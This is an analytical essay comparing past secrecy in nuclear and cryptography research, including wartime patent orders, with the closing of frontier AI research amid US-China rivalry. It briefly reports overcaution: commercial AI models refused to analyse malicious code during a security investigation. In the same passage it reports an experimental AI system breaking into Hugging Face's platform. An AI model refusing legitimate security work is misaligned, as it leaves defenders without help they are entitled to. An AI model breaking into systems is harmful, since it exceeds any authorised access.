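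In 1979, the U.S. government sued The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, to stop it from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Government lawyers argued that Morland had combined facts in a way that made them dangerous, even if some were already public. They did not argue that he had used stolen or classified documents. Judge Robert Warren found that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources, and he blocked it. In September, before a higher court could rule, another publication printed similar information and the government's case collapsed.

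Energy Department officials nevertheless told Congress that the law had worked. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that the law had not suppressed the information, and asked whether the threat of the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself. A department lawyer replied that this "may very well be true". The George Washington Law Review article printed with the committee's report argued that Congress had mainly been thinking of information held by the government, and that applying the rule to private ideas would almost certainly violate the constitution's protection of free speech. No higher court has settled the matter.

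The government's reasons had also changed since 1946, when fear of a particular rival helped to create the restriction. By 1979, fear of misuse was enough to maintain it. The Soviet Union had possessed hydrogen bombs since the 1950s and had little to learn from Morland. When the Energy Department defended the law in 1980, it stressed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries and to terrorists.

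### Why cryptography stayed open

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work on codes. In the United States, this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. University researchers then began using ideas from computer science to design powerful new encryption. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. It was also protecting American equipment that stayed in use for decades.

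In April 1977 two NSA officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over cryptographic work. NSF staff had already checked and found that no such directive covered research. One of the officials said the NSA would have to get a law passed. The agency sought a law limiting publication but could not persuade Congress, according to a history summarised in The Encryption Compendium.

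Encryption researchers also came under pressure to keep their work secret. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a letter warning the organisers of a 1977 engineering conference that presenting papers on encryption might break the arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The conference went ahead, and professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would defend them. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and threatened him with two years in prison if he described it to anyone but federal agents. It withdrew the order within a few months, after public protests.

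The law was less favourable to the NSA than these threats implied. In May 1978 the Justice Department's constitutional lawyers advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists outside the government to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The government kept this opinion to itself until a House subcommittee printed it in 1980. The House Committee on Government Operations also found "no shred of evidence" that ideas in cryptography were born classified. The atomic law covered a defined subject, and Congress had never passed an equivalent for cryptography.

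The two sides then negotiated. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer rejected compulsory review and in 1981 recommended a voluntary system, in which authors could send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or delays, and a five-member panel would hear disputes, but neither authors nor publishers had to comply. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it had resolved those concerns with the authors.

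This record is encouraging but covers an unusually small field. A few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA, which reviewed the papers, understood the subject as well as they did. Even so, the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get through review, especially as private companies took more interest. AI has far more researchers and papers, and much of the expertise a government would need to review AI research is inside the companies it would be reviewing.

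Business interest in encryption helped to keep research on it open. A 1981 report for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argued that companies, as well as soldiers and diplomats, needed good codes to transfer money, protect trade secrets and keep records confidential. National security was now an argument for open research as well as against it, since weak encryption would leave American companies exposed to foreign spies.

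By the 1990s the main dispute was over software. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported that the Clinton administration was using Cold War rules that treated encryption exports like weapons sales. Dam and Lin (1996), *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a National Research Council panel's report, called for looser controls. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had meanwhile sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour, holding that the export rules unlawfully restrained speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in early 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The ruling is therefore weaker as precedent than people often suppose. It also came after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the courts never had to decide the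 question at the height of the Cold War.

### The line around university research

While the NSA was bargaining with cryptographers, other agencies were applying export law to science more generally. In February 1980 the organisers of a conference on computer memory learned that they needed an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

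In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the Corson panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, some of it useful to its armed forces, and had given spying assignments to some exchange visitors. But it found that universities and open publication accounted for "very little" of the loss. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, which it said would slow American science, interfere with the training of engineers and reduce access to Soviet research.

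The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with little time between basic science and its use. It had to have a direct military application or involve production methods with both civilian and military uses. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. The United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls. If research met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the government could bar citizens of certain countries from the project and ask for 60 days to comment on a paper, but the university would still decide whether to publish it.

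President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If security required control over federally funded research, agencies were to classify it, and to decide whether to do so before awarding the money. Scientists would then know the terms at the start and could refuse them. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a comment in Physics Today that November, said scientists had "fought hard for this policy".

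The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export control laws are statutes, so an agency could still use them to restrict unclassified research, which had worried scientists in 1980. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called this a loophole. It also criticized the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive for not mentioning the need to preserve openness.

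Export regulations narrowed the loophole by adopting a similar exemption, the fundamental research exclusion. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the directive as still in force, though under growing pressure. The directive has always covered only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it excludes proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. Because it is a presidential policy, a later president could also replace it without asking Congress.

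### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Four differences help to explain why nuclear weapons research closed while cryptography stayed open. The table compares both with frontier AI.

| | Nuclear weapons after 1946 | Cryptography around 1980 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the work | The government | The NSA for secret work; the NSF and companies for open work | Mostly private companies |
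| Who controlled the materials | The government, by law | Nobody; it needed only ordinary computers | Companies, subject to export controls on chips |
| What industry wanted | Access to the government's knowledge | Strong encryption to use and sell | Freedom to sell, with many methods kept private |
| What courts could do | Little, because secrecy came with contracts and permits | Protect researchers who wanted to publish | Protect those who want to publish, but not make a company do so |

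The closure depended more on which agency paid for research than on government funding itself. Wartime radar was also a secret government project, yet officials released much of that research after 1945, which greatly benefited universities and companies, including some in the Soviet Union. Federal spending on basic research then grew from $162 million in 1952 to an estimated $4.5 billion in 1980, while most of the work stayed open. Over the same period, the Defense Department's share fell from 44 per cent to less than 10 per cent as civilian agencies such as the NSF took over more of the funding. Those agencies had less reason for secrecy, and the NSF had no power to classify anything.

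The government's monopoly on nuclear materials was probably more important, because it brought nearly everyone in the field under government rules. But two cases are too few to separate these causes, and a more obvious difference between the bomb and a code is that members of Congress had just seen the bomb destroy two cities. If an AI system caused or nearly caused a disaster, Congress might accept controls that now seem extreme, regardless of who had paid for the research.

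Private funding makes it harder for the American government to close AI research as it closed nuclear physics. The government cannot attach grant conditions to research it does not fund, and there is no AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress could pass one, but leading AI companies already have customers around the world and would lose business under strict secrecy. Control over chips may also reduce the demand for secrecy, since Washington can try to deny a rival the hardware without restricting the research. Aschenbrenner argues, however, that stolen methods would cancel out the hardware advantage.

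The protections that kept cryptography research open help less when a company would rather not publish. Davida and Bernstein wanted to make their work public, and the government tried to stop them. A frontier AI company can keep its findings secret for commercial reasons, and the constitutional right to publish does not require it to share them. It could also accept secrecy as a condition of a defence contract, much as nuclear contractors did. University researchers and companies that release open-weight models are in a position more like the cryptographers'.

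The fundamental research exclusion also treats university and company researchers differently. Researchers lose its protection if they accept restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. If the government put a new AI training method on its export control list, a university group preparing to publish it could still discuss it with a Chinese student. A company keeping the same method as a trade secret might need a licence to explain it to one of its own Chinese engineers.

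## Does secrecy help a country stay ahead in AI?

Secrecy helps a country stay ahead only if it delays rivals by more than it slows the country's own researchers. American physicists probably managed this in 1940, when they withheld a result on carbon that might have corrected a German mistake. AI companies have a harder task, because they have more rivals and sell models built on their discoveries to customers all over the world. The gain also depends on what a country keeps secret, because training methods, model weights and safety tests reach foreign laboratories in different ways.

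### Which kinds of openness shrink a lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between several choices a developer can make separately, including whether to be open about its science and code, its safety methods, what its systems can do, and its goals. He asked which kinds of openness would be good for the world rather than for one country, but his answers depend largely on how each would affect the leader's margin over its rivals.

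If competitors share their science and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more groups can build something close to the best system. Bostrom worried, as Aschenbrenner later did, that a developer with a small lead has no time to be careful. If a very advanced system needed six months of extra safety work, a developer three months ahead, roughly the American position in December 2026, would have to give up its lead to do it. A safety measure that slows the system down causes the same problem. Having more groups near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without precautions.

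Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was plainly good, as long as it didn't reveal much else. Outsiders are especially useful in safety work, because developers get clearer feedback on performance than on safety and so can more easily fool themselves about safety. Openness about what systems can do gives governments time to prepare, but may also intensify the race. Openness about goals should build trust, since rivals who expect to share in the winner's success have less reason to rush.

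Anything a laboratory publishes many years before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway. A project could therefore publish freely at first and become secretive later, with little effect on the end of the race. But as Bostrom saw, nobody can rely on a developer's promise to share the benefits of AI if the developer may stop sharing when it matters most.

Sharing methods would also make hardware more important, and the United States has much more of it than China. An American company that published everything would lose its advantage in methods but keep its advantage in chips, so openness would narrow the American lead without necessarily ending it. How much it would narrow depends on how fast ideas spread and how much secrecy harms research, and Bostrom had no measurements of either.

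### What wartime patent secrecy hid and what it cost

Some of the best measurements of how secrecy affects invention come from the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to keep an application secret for as long as disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Daniel Gross (2022) studied the effects of this programme in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

Patent examiners sent defence-related applications to a special office, where staff from four wartime agencies evaluated them. A recommendation from any one agency was enough for a secrecy order. The inventor could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In the broad category that included radar, the share was between a quarter and a third. In November 1945 the Patent Office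 cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on a single day.

Because secrecy ended so suddenly, an application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross could therefore compare long secrecy with short, allowing for differences between technologies and years. He left out the atomic bomb patents, which the cancellation did not cover.

To test whether the orders hid anything, he took technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and counted how often other patents and books used them. Their use jumped in 1945, as the orders ended. Words from patents that officials had evaluated but left public showed no such jump in books. This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print for years, but foreign governments may still have known about them. Soviet spies were working inside the atomic project during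 the same war, and what they learned did not appear in print either.

Secrecy held back later inventions. Gross measured this using citations, the references in new patents to older ones. Secret patents from 1940 stayed hidden much longer than those from 1945. After comparing each group with public patents of the same type and year, he found that the 1945 patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation. The difference was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-up work, after which inventors caught up. He found no such effect for the government's own research contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with approved partners.

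Firms also moved away from the restricted fields. The larger the share of a firm's wartime applications in a field that became secret, the less likely the firm was to patent there after the war, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government research contracts reacted most. Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation because he would expect large firms to react more strongly if firms had only changed how they protected their ideas. Sales also suffered for a time. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, but the shortfall had disappeared by 1949.

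Bhaven Sampat of Arizona State University described the same pattern of results at a research security workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). He wanted new restrictions on research to be as narrow as possible and suggested giving them expiry dates so officials would have to reconsider them. He also asked whether agencies could introduce them gradually, so researchers could measure the good and bad effects.

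The result for contractors may be the most relevant to AI. A large company can keep building on its own secrets, as the contractors did, while universities and small firms cannot. National secrecy might therefore do little harm to the biggest AI companies but a lot to everyone else. Losing a generation of follow-up work would also do more harm in AI than in wartime chemistry, because AI changes so much in three or four years.

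### The case for closing the leaks

Anthropic proposed a narrower kind of closure in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026 that describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028 and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind and their cheap models have spread around the world. Anthropic argues that the United States may be able to lock in the longer lead if it quickly stops Chinese companies from getting access to American chips despite the export controls and from copying American models through distillation.

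Distillation saves a laboratory much of the expense of working out how to teach a model to answer well, and it doesn't require stealing files. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions on who may use American models. The company cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher, who said that distillation saves Chinese companies from investing in their own training data.

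On chips, the evidence includes a criminal case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. In May, American law did not prevent this, because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. China cannot easily make up the shortage at home. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimated that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its chip controls.

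These facts show that the leaks exist, but not that they explain most of China's progress. Anthropic does not estimate how far behind a Chinese model would be without distillation, or give a calculation for its figure of 12 to 24 months. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells access to closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese open-weight models. It recommends action against distillation, tighter chip controls and government support for exports of American AI, and would benefit from all three. Its argument could still be correct, but an estimate from a source without a commercial interest would be more convincing.

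The American rules of November 2026 may soon provide a test of Anthropic's claim, because they restrict the route through foreign data centres that the company described. Ahmed estimates that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, which is still below Anthropic's range. If the controls work as intended and the gap remains at about three months through 2027, Anthropic's claim will be hard to defend.

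Anthropic badly wants a longer lead over China, but its recommendations concern chips and customers and would leave universities free to publish. It shares Bostrom's concern about a close race, arguing that in such a race companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

### Openness as a way to compete

Chinese companies have used openness to win customers. The best-known early success was DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. By August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026). The ranking leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it overstates the Chinese share of the market. But it does show that many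 developers will give up some quality for a cheaper model they can adapt.

In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI system broke into the platform of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts that limits on American developers could keep powerful models from spreading once comparable ones are free to download.

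A country can gain from releasing open models even if they are not the best, because developers build products around a model and switching later takes effort. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that America's focus on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open models. Anthropic disagrees, noting that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones and that investors doubt whether the models can make money. Nobody has a good estimate of what the wider use of open models is worth to a national economy.

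The US government accepted much of the argument for openness in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan encouraged American open-source and open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become global standards in business and academic research, but left developers to decide whether to release their models. The administration still wanted to restrict hardware, and the plan called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. American open models are not yet ahead of Moonshot's Kimi.

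Open releases help rivals too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Chinese users allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, even though the licence prohibited it. But developers of open-weight models usually withhold their training data and code, so a company can attract users around the world while keeping much of its method secret.

Openness also helps attract researchers. Bostrom observed that the most talented young scientists have the most to gain from publishing, because papers show other employers what they can do. A laboratory that forbids publishing may have to offer more money or better equipment. At the National Academies workshop, Susan Martinis of the University of Illinois said that Chinese students used to want to stay in the United States and now want to go home, though she knew of no measurements of such a change. Sampat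 described two studies of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that began in 2018. One suggested that it harmed Chinese researchers with American collaborators, and the other that it harmed American researchers with Chinese collaborators. Such a restriction can therefore slow a rival and still leave the country that imposes it worse off.

### Will China stop releasing its best models?

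In 2026, several observers began to expect China to stop releasing its strongest models openly. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts were warning that tighter rules might come soon, because Chinese open models were approaching the frontier. On 1 October, Fedasiuk forecast that China would close its models. Two weeks later, the Chinese government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The United States had taken a similar step in June, when it asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from some of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted.

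Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reported that China's draft export curbs would ban exports of the core technology of large models that companies had trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for defence and other sensitive uses. The draft could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

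The draft export rules have generous exceptions. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they do not cover foreigners' access to a model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). They also leave out technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. A Chinese company could therefore sell access to its strongest model worldwide but might need a licence to release the weights, which would make its business much like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

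Rivalry is only one possible reason for China's draft export controls. The commerce ministry cited national security and the danger of AI systems that write malicious software by themselves. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministry regards the revision as routine and not directed at any country. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) were more direct about competition and said China needed to stop core technologies from leaving the country. There are also commercial motives. Dina's *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's suggestion that Chinese laboratories could charge cloud companies for hosting their open-weight models.

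In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thought in August that the Chinese government had not yet decided. He noted that people had been predicting closure since DeepSeek's release in January 2025, yet Chinese companies had kept publishing models. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for open source and openness, but also for security and control. After the draft appeared, Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply of open models, without doing so.

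The public consultation closed on 15 November, and in early December the strongest Chinese model that outsiders could measure was still free to download. If China closes its models mainly to protect its lead over other countries, it will have given up some open research because of rivalry. The race argument is that open societies will do this, on the assumption that China has little openness to lose.

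### How long each kind of secret lasts

The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly shows how long AI secrets give an advantage. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. Raschka put it at 93 days for the best open-weight model in December 2026. The two estimates used different methods, so it is uncertain how much the gap has shrunk. But secrecy and chip controls together now keep the leading American companies only about three months ahead, unless they have much stronger unreleased models.

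Aschenbrenner estimated that AI efficiency improves roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a rival that learned every method three months late would need about a third more computing power to keep up. Methods would have to stay secret for about two years to match an elevenfold advantage in chips, though the two advantages are linked because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods. Aschenbrenner also accepted that security might slow research by a tenth. A leader slowed by that much would lose a three-month advantage in two and a half years if a rival did its own research at the old pace. A rival that only copied would stay three months behind.

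Unreleased model weights are the easiest AI secret to protect, because few people need a copy and a rival cannot work out the same weights by reasoning. They can stay secret until someone steals or releases them, and after that the leak cannot be undone. But the secret loses value much sooner, once other companies train equally good models.

Training methods are hard to keep secret because researchers take them along when they change jobs, and competitors may discover them independently. Secrecy probably delays their spread by months, and perhaps by more than a year when only a few people understand a method and it can't be inferred from the finished product. Competitors can start copying a model's abilities the day it goes on sale. A company can prevent this only by refusing to sell the model, but it would then lose the revenue that funds the next one.

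A strict legal ban on publishing university research might work for several years in a small field, as the wartime orders did. AI is a much larger field, and most of the researchers a ban would stop from building on new results would be in the country that imposed it.

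## How much AI research has closed, and is rivalry the cause?

American companies that build frontier AI models now choose to withhold many of their methods, though the United States has not banned the publication of AI research. They mostly cite competition with other companies and fear of misuse. Rivalry with China is a clearer cause at American universities, where researchers still want to publish but the government pressures them through grants and investigations.

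### How the companies closed

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, then the most capable AI model, gave the model's exam scores but left out its size, training data, computing power and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, and named no foreign rival. Its main competitor at the time was Google, also based in California.

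Google had already seen a competitor benefit from its open research. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) quotes the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, who calls this a cautionary tale. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody paid Google for it.

Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made publishing harder by April 2025. Seven current and former scientists there told the Financial Times about stricter vetting meant to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and one researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers now, according to the newspaper's report as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind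 is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind also held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* records the laboratory's reply that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

The accounts are anonymous, but they agree on a commercial motive. Fear of China does not explain why a laboratory would hide its own models' poor results, since publishing them would hardly help a Chinese company catch up. The embargo may still slow Chinese researchers. It lasts six months, about twice the gap between the best American and Chinese models in December 2026, so a method may have lost much of its value by the time Google publishes it.

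Google was slow with safety information too. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview and waited three weeks before publishing a model card, a six-page document on the model's abilities and risks. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the lawmakers complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations and said the delay broke a commitment the company had made at a summit. A competitor could copy little from such a document, so a hurry to release the product is a more likely reason for the delay than trade secrets or rivalry with China.

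Meta stayed open for longer. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the race argument for closing models in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that closing them would not keep them from China and would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. He added that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not rely on selling access to models for its income. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that new safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it released openly. By then, its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers, and it was spending billions of dollars on a new laboratory. Although Zuckerberg cited safety, the need to earn something from that spending was probably a large part of the reason for the retreat.

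Many smaller companies never published much in the first place. John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works, and his team examined 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. They found that more than half had never produced a paper or preprint with an employee as first or corresponding author. OpenAI received nearly 40 per cent of all the citations in the study, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies release much of their work, so it exaggerates how little they disclose. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, offers a commercial explanation. A drug company can publish a discovery and rely on a patent to protect it, but an AI company often gains little by disclosing an advance. Companies would have this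 reason to withhold research even if China had no AI industry.

### What Anthropic removed from an outside assessment

Anthropic's case is harder to classify because the company voluntarily gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

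Outsiders cannot properly check this finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the missing material in general terms. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration can continue. He accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but suggested that Congress should demand the full version.

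A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. The letter does not mention China. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

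Commercial advantage, safety and national rivalry could all have played a part. Evidence about how AI speeds up research would be as useful to OpenAI and Google as to Moonshot. Anthropic has called on AI companies to pace their progress, so it also has a safety reason not to show others how to go faster. And in *2028* it argued for a longer American lead over China. But if China had been its only worry, Anthropic could have offered to show the evidence in confidence to a committee of an allied parliament. This suggests that the company was at least as worried about its American competitors, though it isn't decisive, since committees sometimes leak.

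The redactions matter most when a company and its evaluator disagree. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models has a public version and a private one, which METR saw. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of only the public version can't easily judge who was right.

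Anthropic's redactions were not unusual. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worry about trade secrets. Safety is a more convincing reason for withholding whole models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who believed that AI's power was growing dangerously faster than people's control over it. People with that fear would want to withhold the models even if their company had no competitors.

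### Open results from closed models

The same companies published a lot of science in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Later that month OpenAI published a machine-checked proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also posted its own refutation.

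Other people soon built on the result. By the end of November researchers had used OpenAI's refutation to devise new attacks on structured lattices, mathematical objects that some encryption relies on, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers.)

All this is strong evidence that AI companies have not stopped publishing altogether. But a mathematician can check a proof without learning how OpenAI trained the model that wrote it, so publishing the proof advertises the model while revealing very little about how to build one. The companies share much of what their models discover but withhold how they build the models, as one would expect from businesses protecting a product. A government concerned only with the race might want to keep both secret, since a rival's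 scientists can also use new mathematics.

Publishing results openly also does not give everyone the same chance to produce new ones. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) points out that Alpöge worked at a private company with access to the most advanced models and tools, not in a university mathematics department.

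### Weaknesses in encryption

Cryptography is a harder test, because a published result can help an attacker. In November 2026 Anthropic published findings on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The company had shown them to outside cryptographers on 16 November, and CIRG issued its assessment two weeks later. The main finding was a new quantum attack, but breaking the current American standards with it would take far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 operations, well beyond any conceivable machine. CIRG welcomed the disclosure and asked AI companies to also report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) likewise reported that the findings weakened the mathematics only slightly.

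The companies handled another set of discoveries very differently. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

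Officials' fear of China is more explicit here than in the other company cases. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed the claim that it was slowing AI two days after VandeHei's report. In the early 1980s, the agency had worried that a "blockbuster" paper on codes would get past its voluntary review, but in 2026 the companies reported their discoveries to the government themselves.

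However, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have withheld their methods even if China had no AI industry. Criminals could also use a way of breaking the encryption on bank accounts and private messages, and people who find a flaw in widely used software commonly keep the details private until others have had time to fix it.

Pausing the research, rather than only withholding the results, would leave weaknesses undiscovered, including by the people who have to repair them, but the danger of theft by a capable state is a stronger argument for a pause. The companies argued against slowing down, noting that American laboratories were not the only ones. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. On this view, rivalry is a reason to keep investigating, though not necessarily to publish.

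The timing of publication may help show why Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the methods secret. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027. If they publish the methods once most of the internet has followed, they will have delayed open research to prevent misuse. If the methods are still secret when nobody depends on the old encryption, there must be another reason for withholding them.

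### How funding rules narrow the research exclusion

Most of the pressure on universities to restrict research comes from the government, which usually cites China as the reason. The fundamental research exclusion remains in force, as does the 1985 presidential directive behind it. But the exclusion only removes the need for an export licence. Agencies can still refuse federal grants, and they have used grants to discourage collaborations that the export rules allow.

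Mayer Brown describes how these conditions built up. In January 2021, President Trump issued a memorandum calling for stronger protection of government-supported research. The Biden administration then told agencies to collect more information from universities and require security programmes. The National Science Foundation now restricts funding for people and institutions associated with "malign" foreign talent programmes, which recruit scientists on behalf of a foreign government. In early 2026, the Education Department opened a new system for universities to report foreign gifts and contracts, and the State Department agreed to help check the reports for threats.

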